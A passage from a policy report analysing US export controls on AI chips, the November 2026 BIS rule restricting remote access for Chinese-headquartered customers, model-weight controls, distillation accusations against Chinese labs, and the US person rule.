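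China could also retaliate. When the United States extended controls in 2025 to subsidiaries in which listed Chinese companies held a majority, China announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths. China makes 93 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American weapons makers need. The two governments suspended these measures for a year. The episode shows that China can do serious harm quickly, which is a reason to prefer a narrow restriction that the United States is willing to maintain. American tariffs also contributed to China's response, so the episode doesn't show how China would react to a limit on cloud access alone.

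#### Money, and where the customers would go

Restrictions would drive away some of cloud companies' customers and add to their compliance work. American companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out that cloud companies' compliance systems are based on nearly twenty years of not treating computing power as an export. Providers would also have to do most of the checking, because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

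Supporters reply that the rentals may also cost American AI developers business, because Chinese developers can use American chips to build competing models. A well-designed rule could spare most customers. Tan suggests restricting access only to chips that are barred from export, which would not affect video streaming, storage or office software. Tan also suggests examining licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The House bill would allow this design but not require it.

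Foreign data centers might respond by buying Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. A country that moved to Chinese hardware might also adopt Chinese technical standards. Tan notes that Southeast Asia's co-location market should grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Governments in the region may resent American rules about whom their companies can serve, whatever chips those companies use.

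For now, data centers have few alternatives to American chips. The American Action Forum reports that Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export. The risk that data centers will switch to Chinese chips will grow if Huawei can increase production. Until then, a data center would probably lose more business by giving up American chips than by giving up its Chinese customers, unless those customers had reserved most of its capacity.

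#### What American intelligence might lose

One argument for leaving access open is that shutting out Chinese customers might reduce what the United States learns about China's progress in AI. Chinese developers who rent from an American provider run their work on machines that the provider can technically monitor, and the government can use its surveillance powers to obtain information from that provider. Outsiders cannot judge how much the government learns this way now, and Tan treats the value of this intelligence as an open question for Congress.

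The intelligence argument applies much better to American providers than to foreign ones. A Japanese or Indonesian cloud company with its own chips does not give American agencies the same legal access. Intelligence value is therefore a reason to hesitate before closing data centers in Virginia to Chinese customers, but a weak reason to leave the larger market in Southeast Asia unregulated. The argument also conflicts with the worry about displacement, because customers who moved from Malaysia to Virginia would be easier to watch.

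## The United States rule of November 2026 on remote access

On 16 November 2026, while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in Congress, BIS released its own rule on remote access to advanced chips. It is an interim final rule. Agencies often use this form in emergencies because it takes effect before they consider public comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for skipping advance notice. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

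BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the dispute behind this arrangement. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

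The rule creates an end-use control on chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies and requires licences for chips going to five more countries. It also tightens the checks at chip foundries and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

The new end-use control is section 744.24 of the EAR. As the Bureau of Industry and Security and Morrison Foerster describe it, a company needs a licence for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer if four things are true:

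1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer or other product containing such chips, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.
2. The company knows, at the time of the transaction, that the item will go into a data center that serves certain customers.
3. Those customers have their headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or their ultimate parent company does. Hong Kong counts as part of China.
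4. The data center gives them access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

The restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not, as Johnson describes it, on whether the data center is in a country under an arms embargo. The data center can be in any foreign country, so a cluster in Japan or Norway that serves a Shanghai company needs the same permission as one in Malaysia.

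Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier that delivers 2,000 B200s to a Japanese cloud company could hardly claim not to know if that company had announced a large contract with Tencent. If the cloud company had no Chinese customers and showed no sign of looking for any, the supplier would not need a licence under this section. BIS expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

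The headquarters test is met if either the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by signing a contract through its Singaporean subsidiary. The test may also cover a Shanghai company owned by a German carmaker. A start-up that Chinese engineers founded and then moved to Singapore seems to fall outside the test if it has no parent company in China, even if Chinese investors own part of it.

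The control covers "direct or indirect" access, which makes it harder to evade through intermediaries. If a Malaysian reseller rents 1,000 H100s from a local data center and passes the access on to a developer in Shenzhen, the data center is still supplying that developer. The wording also seems to include managed platforms, which the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would leave out.

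BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. BIS could approve a cluster for a Chinese bank and refuse one for a laboratory with military ties. It could also approve a cluster on condition that the data center screen its other customers.

#### Later changes of use

A cloud company's customers may change many times during the life of a chip, so Section 744.24 also applies if a data center begins supplying Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if they had no part in the original purchase.

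Suppose a Thai company lawfully imports 1,000 H100s to serve a local bank. The bank cancels its contract, and the company offers remote access to all the chips to a developer in Shenzhen. This requires a licence because the use changes from a permitted one to a restricted one, even though the chips don't move or change owner. BIS had suggested in May 2025 that a change of use could count as an in-country transfer, but only for AI that would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The new section extends this to commercial work.

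#### No exemption for small American content

The EAR's *de minimis* rule sets a 25 percent threshold for American content in foreign-made products. A Korean manufacturer might sell a complete data center module, with its own building, generators and cooling, in which American chips account for 20 percent of the price. Morrison Foerster explains that the seller cannot rely on the rule if anyone in the supply chain knows of a restricted use. The American chips inside the module remain subject to section 744.24.

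The new rule also keeps the worldwide scope of the controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even though it repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster regards as a major development.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security than advanced AI models.

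This exemption will be difficult to apply to some of the largest customers. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance runs social media services, so both need recommender systems. Both have also reportedly trained their leading language models on chips in Southeast Asia. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to ByteDance can count them easily, but it also needs to know whether ByteDance is using them to recommend videos or to train a chatbot. A classifier that separates training from inference could not establish this, because companies train recommender systems too. The provider may have to rely on the customer's word, or set aside separate machines for exempt work and monitor what runs on them.

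#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia and Tencent's in Japan are both large enough for this provision to matter, if those rentals are still running.

The warning refers to future exports, which suggests that BIS would punish a data center mainly by refusing it more chips. That is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, because few suppliers outside the United States can offer comparable chips. An operator that has all the hardware it needs and several years left on a Chinese contract has less to lose. The rule also gives some shipments already on their way a separate 30-day grace period.

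### The licence requirement for five countries

A company now also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Vietnam and much of the Gulf.

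For the five countries, the destination alone is enough to require a licence. BIS does not have to prove that anyone knew about a Chinese customer, and the requirement does not depend on the 12 million TPP threshold. A Malaysian university that orders a single server may need a licence, unless one of BIS's standing exceptions applies.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country requirement. Stan says the exemption depends on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster specify must be filed by the exporter or other party supplying the chips. A data center that Microsoft owns in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. The exemption protects the billions of dollars that American companies are investing in the region, but it gives local cloud companies a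 reason to complain of unequal treatment.

The exemption does not extend to section 744.24. If the American company rents more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, that use still needs a licence.

BIS also wants foreign governments to help with enforcement. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists possible penalties, including import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower country status under American export rules. BIS could also add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

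### What 12 million TPP allows

The threshold in numbers of chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 per B200 ≈ 333 B200s

At eight chips per server, that is about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s. A provider with both kinds has to add their TPP together. A customer with 400 H100s and 200 B200s would have access to about 13.5 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither group of chips does alone.

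The clusters in earlier reports compare with the threshold as follows.

| Cluster | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip B200 server | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| 2,048 H800s, used for DeepSeek-V3 | 32 million | 2.7 times |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times |

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A Chinese developer can therefore rent 750 H100s for years without triggering section 744.24. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. On 760 chips of the same speed, that would take:

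2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about 153 days

Training a model of that kind in five months, compared with about two on DeepSeek's own cluster, is slow but feasible. That pace is much less useful for catching up with the models of late 2026. Companies also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts, and a developer with one small cluster would have to postpone this work while its main model trained.

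A calculation over a full year gives a similar picture. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips achieve 30 percent of that speed:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 31.6 million seconds × 0.3 ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is nearly three times the computing used in Open Athena's Marin run, but a training run on the scale of GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would take almost three years. The threshold therefore allows university research, small commercial models and the adaptation of existing models, but makes it very hard to train a frontier model at one site.

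It also creates an odd difference between buying and renting. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan needs a licence to buy one H100, but under section 744.24 a Japanese provider can rent it 750 H100s without a licence. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but it covers only large rentals. The difference is easier to justify if the main concern is frontier training, because requiring a licence for every small cloud account would burden many companies and reveal little about such training.

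#### Whose computing counts

Descriptions of the rule differ slightly on how to total computing power across customers. BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a listed place, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies." If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one data center, they have 1.6 million TPP each and 15.8 million together. The operator would be over the threshold if the total is taken per data center, but not if it is taken per customer.

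Shared machines also make it harder to prove how much computing a customer uses. A cloud may hold 10,000 chips in one pool and send each job to whichever chips are free. A Chinese customer might use 200 at a time but could in principle use any of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would make the customer's share easier to prove. BIS accepted in 2009 that a shared cloud could not produce certain usage records, but providers may now have to keep records of that kind.

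### Training split between providers

Section 744.24 adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so the sites don't need to be close together.

This works well for a single cloud company. If it rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and 500 in Osaka and runs the two sites as one system, it needs a licence because the linked sites total 15.8 million TPP, though each has only 7.9 million.

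The result is less certain if the developer rents the same chips from two unrelated companies and uses DiLoCo to train one model across both sites. BIS might argue that the sites are digitally linked and replicate data, since each holds a copy of the same model. But the customer's software joins them. The two companies don't share resources or balance work between their facilities, and each sees an ordinary customer below the threshold. Even if BIS won that argument, it would still have to show that someone supplying the chips knew about the arrangement.

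More providers would allow a larger run. Suppose the developer rents 750 H100s from each of eight companies, 6,000 in total. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight reduces effective computing power by roughly a third, so the 6,000 chips would do the work of about 4,000 at one site. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would then take about 29 days. This estimate assumes that the sites are well connected and that distributed training works as well for a model of V3's size as it has for smaller ones. Published experiments have not yet shown that it works as well at that size.

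Some work is much easier to split. A developer can run separate experiments at separate providers with no connection between them. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers don't need fast links to the ones that update the weights. For such work, the practical obstacle is the number of contracts the developer has to sign.

This evasion is harder at larger scale. To match Tencent's reported 15,000 B200s without passing the threshold at any one provider, a company would have to negotiate with at least 46 unrelated providers and hope that none noticed. A mid-sized laboratory that needs only three or four providers is far more likely to succeed.

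The five-country licence requirement could close part of this gap. If cloud companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all need licences for their chips, BIS can require each one to report its large customers and then compare the reports. BIS would have to recognize shell companies that belong to the same developer, but it would see more than any single provider does. Providers in Japan, where Tencent rented its chips, and exempt American companies do not need these licences, so BIS cannot require reports from them this way.

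### What remains outside the rule

The rule requires a licence because somebody ships a chip, passes it on or changes its use. It does not declare remote access to be an export.

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on logins without overturning it entirely. The part of that position that survives limits the rule's practical effect.

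The rule's largest omission is data centers in the United States, because chips bought and used there are never exported. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Malaysia could therefore try to rent one in Virginia, as Tan warned before the rule appeared.

Hosted software is also outside section 744.24, which covers advanced computing hardware and related software and technology. BIS's 2014 opinion therefore still helps vendors of hosted chip-design tools.

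BIS also cannot use this section against a data center that has only Huawei chips, unless it can show that American export rules apply to those chips. This limit matters little while Huawei's chips are scarce, but would matter more if Chinese companies began building large data centers abroad with their own hardware.

### Reactions

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". He added that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy". The rule is less absolute, since BIS can license large rentals and small ones need no licence under section 744.24. Senators are pursuing other bills, including one to track AI chips after export and one to let Congress review licences for China.

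China's Commerce Ministry objected to the rule on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction".

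The complaint about jurisdiction has a basis in the rule, since a Thai company may own its chips outright and break no Thai law, yet need permission from Washington before it accepts a Chinese customer. The American answer is that the chips stay subject to the EAR wherever they go, and that the buyer could have known this when it ordered them. That answer is more convincing for chips bought after 19 November than for those bought when BIS was telling the industry that renting out computing power was not an export.

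China's threat is credible, given the effect of its rare earth restrictions in 2025, but it was conditional, and the ministry also asked for talks. President Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule and expected to meet President Xi Jinping there. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The US government withdrew its chip-design letters in 2025 as part of a trade deal, so Chinese companies have some reason to hope that this rule is negotiable too.

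Singapore and Malaysia had responded to the Megaspeed affair the week before. The Associated Press reports that Singapore confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country welcomed data centers but would not let anyone use it "to get around export controls". Both governments were addressing the movement of chips, which their own customs and trade laws cover. Stopping smuggled servers is a much smaller commitment than asking local companies to give up lawful Chinese customers. The difference matters because the United States has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion.

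In South Korea, the concern was manufacturing. *US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia* (Lee Hyeong-du, 2026), an article in the Korean-language *Electronic Times*, reports fears that the narrower foundry provisions will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. They had used the simpler route, meant for approved packaging companies, to process orders quickly for chip designers in third countries.

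Cloud companies have more to gain from the details of section 744.24. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for comments. Operators will probably want a clear rule on shared pools of chips, and a definition of linked data centers that does not depend on what a customer's software does. BIS has the opposite interest on the definition, because a narrow one would make it safer to divide a training run across data centers.

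#### Were earlier rentals legal?

The rule also contains assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable. They matter because a company that was already in violation before November 2026 could face penalties for past rentals, rather than only having to change its future conduct.

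Wiley Rein's account favours the companies because it states, citing BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, that American export controls did not bar such rentals before the rule. BIS also says in its summary that the rule "establishes new restrictions", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that ordinary rentals were already unlawful.

BIS has a stronger case in some circumstances, such as the military and weapons-related training covered by its May 2025 statement. Some suppliers may also have broken licence conditions or sold chips directly to Chinese subsidiaries. BIS does not need to treat a normal login as an export in any of these cases.

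The government's best-known actions since the rule took effect are the Entity List additions of 23 November and the criminal charges of 8 December, and both concern the diversion of chips rather than rental. A clearer test of section 744.24 will come after 17 February 2027, when BIS must decide how to treat existing data centers that have kept their Chinese customers without a licence.

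## Model weights, copied outputs and expert staff, 2022 to 2026

The November 2026 rule restricts who can use large numbers of American chips, but developers want those chips mainly to train models. Once a model exists, a rival may be able to copy its weights, train another model on its answers or hire the people who built it. BIS wrote a control on weights in 2025 and withdrew it without enforcing it.

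### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a rival with a model's design and code still can't use it without the trained weights. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to build weapons. Because weights are easy to copy, a single leak could mean permanently losing control of a model.

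BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's ability, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The entry counts operations by the usual rule of six per parameter for each piece of data: two to pass the data through the model and four to work out how to correct the weights. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is:

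6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry would not have affected any existing model. BIS aimed the entry at the next generation of models because smaller ones were already stored around the world and foreign developers had their own.

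#### Open models and modified open models

Published weights were exempt because BIS judged that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being.

A company can also take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. Such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model took 10²⁶ operations, the 25 percent limit would also have been 2.5 × 10²⁵. The rule's preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵, which does not match the entry.

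| Model | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|
| Closed, 9 × 10²⁵ operations | No, below the threshold |
| Closed, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| Open, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | No, because the weights are public |
| Open model of 10²⁶ operations, privately trained with 10²⁵ more | No, the extra training is within the limit |
| Open model of 10²⁶ operations, privately trained with 4 × 10²⁵ more | Yes |

The reference figure could also raise the main threshold. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would be free to export, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened an American control by publishing a better open model.

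#### Who would have needed a licence

Sending covered weights to any country would have required a licence. BIS planned to refuse most applications, except those for 18 listed US partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies that were headquartered in those places or in the United States and stored the weights securely could have used a standing exception, which also covered their sites in most other countries.

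The entry also covered some models trained abroad. If a Shanghai company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on American chips in Malaysia, the weights would have been subject to the EAR because of the chips, and downloading them to China would have required a licence.

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can require a licence. BIS made an exception for covered weights, allowing employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country to work with them whatever their nationality. American laboratories therefore did not need licences for many of their own researchers, but the entry did little to prevent theft by insiders.

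Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule then deleted 4E091. Because the control never operated, there is no evidence to show whether laboratories could have complied with it or whether it would have stopped a transfer.

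### What applies to weights now

No control-list entry now names model weights, so the weights of a general-purpose model on an American server probably count as EAR99 and usually need no licence. An American developer could probably send them to an ordinary commercial customer in Shanghai. The developer would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List. It would also need one if it knew that the weights would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and the administration restricted two Anthropic models on that ground in 2026.

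American export controls are harder to apply to weights trained abroad. The rule that brought those weights under American jurisdiction applied only to models described in 4E091, so it no longer covers any. The Shanghai company in the example would now need permission for a large cluster but could download the weights of any model it trained there.

If Congress or BIS tried again to control model weights, courts might have to decide whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that the answer is unclear and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The encryption cases of the 1990s protected source code because programmers read it. Nobody can read several hundred billion numbers that way, so weights look more like object code, though a researcher who publishes them with a paper has a better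 argument for protection. The 2025 entry largely avoided this problem by exempting published weights.

That exemption also limited what the control could do. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, because a published model still needs chips to run.

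### Do the international lists cover AI models?

Most countries base their control lists on multilateral agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2026, SIPRI published an analysis by Kolja Brockmann of whether those lists cover algorithms, training data and finished models. All three can count as software or technology, but usually only because of their connection to another controlled product.

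Software is controlled if a list entry describes it or if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed product. Technology has to be "required" for the product to reach its controlled performance. Brockmann applies these tests to the stages of building an AI system:

- **Algorithms.** Basic machine-learning methods have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model is controlled. Most are also public, which generally exempts them.
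- **Training data.** Raw data has no particular purpose, but selecting and labelling it can give it one. A set of radar images that a company has labelled to train a missile's targeting system is much closer to the missile than a collection of web pages is to anything on the list.
- **Finished models.** The more closely a developer has trained a model for a controlled product, the more likely it is to meet the tests. A general-purpose language model would usually fail them, even if an army later uses it.

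Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes these cases easier to classify. Ready-made commercial models that also work in weapons or surveillance systems are harder. SIPRI warns that controlling all such models would seriously disrupt ordinary trade.

Unlisted software and technology can still need a licence under "catch-all" controls, which depend on the end use. These controls cover weapons of mass destruction, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. China is under an American arms embargo but not a UN one, so the military provision does not by itself cover a sale to the Chinese armed forces.

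Governments also interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same model might need a licence in one country and not in another. SIPRI recommends that governments publish their interpretations and state which military uses of AI concern them most, such as fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests widening military end-use controls and adding specific sensitive technologies, including facial recognition, to control lists. Published interpretations would help exporters sooner than new Wassenaar list entries, which would need Russia's consent.

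### Training on another model's answers

A developer that cannot obtain a model's weights can still use its answers to train another model. In this technique, called distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the method in a 2015 paper. Their student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces this quantity:

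loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

For example, a teacher might label a picture 70 percent cat, 25 percent lynx and 5 percent dog. The student can learn more from these percentages than from the word "cat" alone, because they show which animals look alike.

Outside customers of a chatbot usually see only its text, so copying one works more simply:

1. The developer writes questions about the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
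2. It sends them to the teacher through ordinary accounts and saves the answers.
3. It discards poor answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025, using its own models, how well training on another model's outputs can work. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

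#### Why export controls miss it

The weights and the program stay on the provider's servers. The customer sends questions and receives text. That text counts as controlled technology only if it contains controlled information, such as a secret chipmaking recipe, and solutions to programming exercises do not contain any. When BIS created 4E091, it left access through applications and programming interfaces unrestricted so that people everywhere could use American models without holding the weights.

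But a technical note in the entry dealt with distillation indirectly. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the teacher was closed, the operations spent training it counted too. A student model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations on the outputs of a closed teacher trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would therefore have passed the threshold. The developer could still have avoided the control by publishing the student's weights, as DeepSeek does with its models.

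Limits on computing power are also poorly suited to catching distillation, because answering questions takes far less computing than training. Suppose a customer collects 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, generating them takes:

16 billion tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

A cluster at the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, running at 30 percent of its rated speed, could do this in about four hours. The text would fill roughly 64 gigabytes and take less than a minute to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

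### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms prohibit using Claude to train competing models.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main skills targeted |
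|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic says the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic used internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms to attribute the accounts to the companies.

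OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide the source of their requests, and that DeepSeek staff had written programs to collect the outputs of American models. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on its work and the work of other American labs.

No court has tested these accusations. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls. The volume of traffic also does not measure how much the Chinese models improved. DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, accounts for about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, or less than 1 percent, though that many good examples could be enough to teach a narrow skill.

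In material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied adding such answers deliberately. DeepSeek did distill its own R1 into smaller models, which shows that the company knows the technique, but not that it used it on Claude or ChatGPT.

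#### The government's response

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The administration promised to share information with American AI companies and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a bill to identify foreign groups that copy closed models in this way and expose those groups to sanctions.

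Such penalties would avoid the question of whether a model's answer is an export, because the government can sanction a company for its conduct. But officials would have to establish who was behind the accounts and distinguish copying from heavy ordinary use, and the companies making the accusations hold much of the evidence. A software company that sends Claude millions of coding tasks may look much like one that is saving the answers to train a model.

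For now, model providers can do the most to limit distillation. They can verify customers, limit suspicious accounts and withhold the detailed reasoning that makes answers most useful for training. These measures make distillation harder but cannot stop it, because any answer useful enough to sell can also be used to train another model.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

Expertise also moves with people, and the United States has restricted some of their work directly. The chip controls of 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) also required "U.S. persons" to have a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China.

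The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. Support means shipping, transferring or servicing items for a factory that makes advanced chips, or helping someone else do so. BIS defined such factories by their products:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors
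- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or below
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 or more layers

The rule applies even if the item is outside the EAR. Suppose a Japanese machine with no controlled American content needs repair in a Shanghai factory. BIS cannot control the machine, but it can require an American engineer employed by the factory to get a licence before fixing it. BIS based the rule on its power to restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, reasoning that advanced chips made in China could contribute to both.

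| | Deemed-export rule | U.S. person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose nationality matters | The person who receives the technology | The person who gives the support |
| What triggers it | Releasing controlled technology or source code | Supplying or servicing items for advanced chip production |
| Must the item be subject to the EAR? | Yes | No |
| Typical case | A factory in Oregon shows its process to a Chinese engineer | An American services a foreign machine in Shanghai |

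ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, quickly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American equipment companies withdrew engineers from the memory maker YMTC, though restrictions on the companies' products were also a reason. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to consider whether their work was now illegal.

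In October 2023, BIS exempted from the rule individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a group of partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. The rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies. They can avoid it by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

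Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much the rule slowed Chinese chipmaking. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the much broader equipment limits that took effect at the same time. Losing American staff did not stop advanced production, since SMIC was producing a 7-nanometer processor for Huawei by the following summer. The rule does not cover Taiwanese or Korean engineers with the same skills.

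### Linwei Ding and the theft of trade secrets

Criminal law can apply to know-how that is not on any control list. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centers. In May 2022, he began copying internal documents about Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that lets thousands of them work together.

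Ding pasted the material into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. The method made the copying harder for Google to detect. By the following spring, he had taken more than a thousand files.

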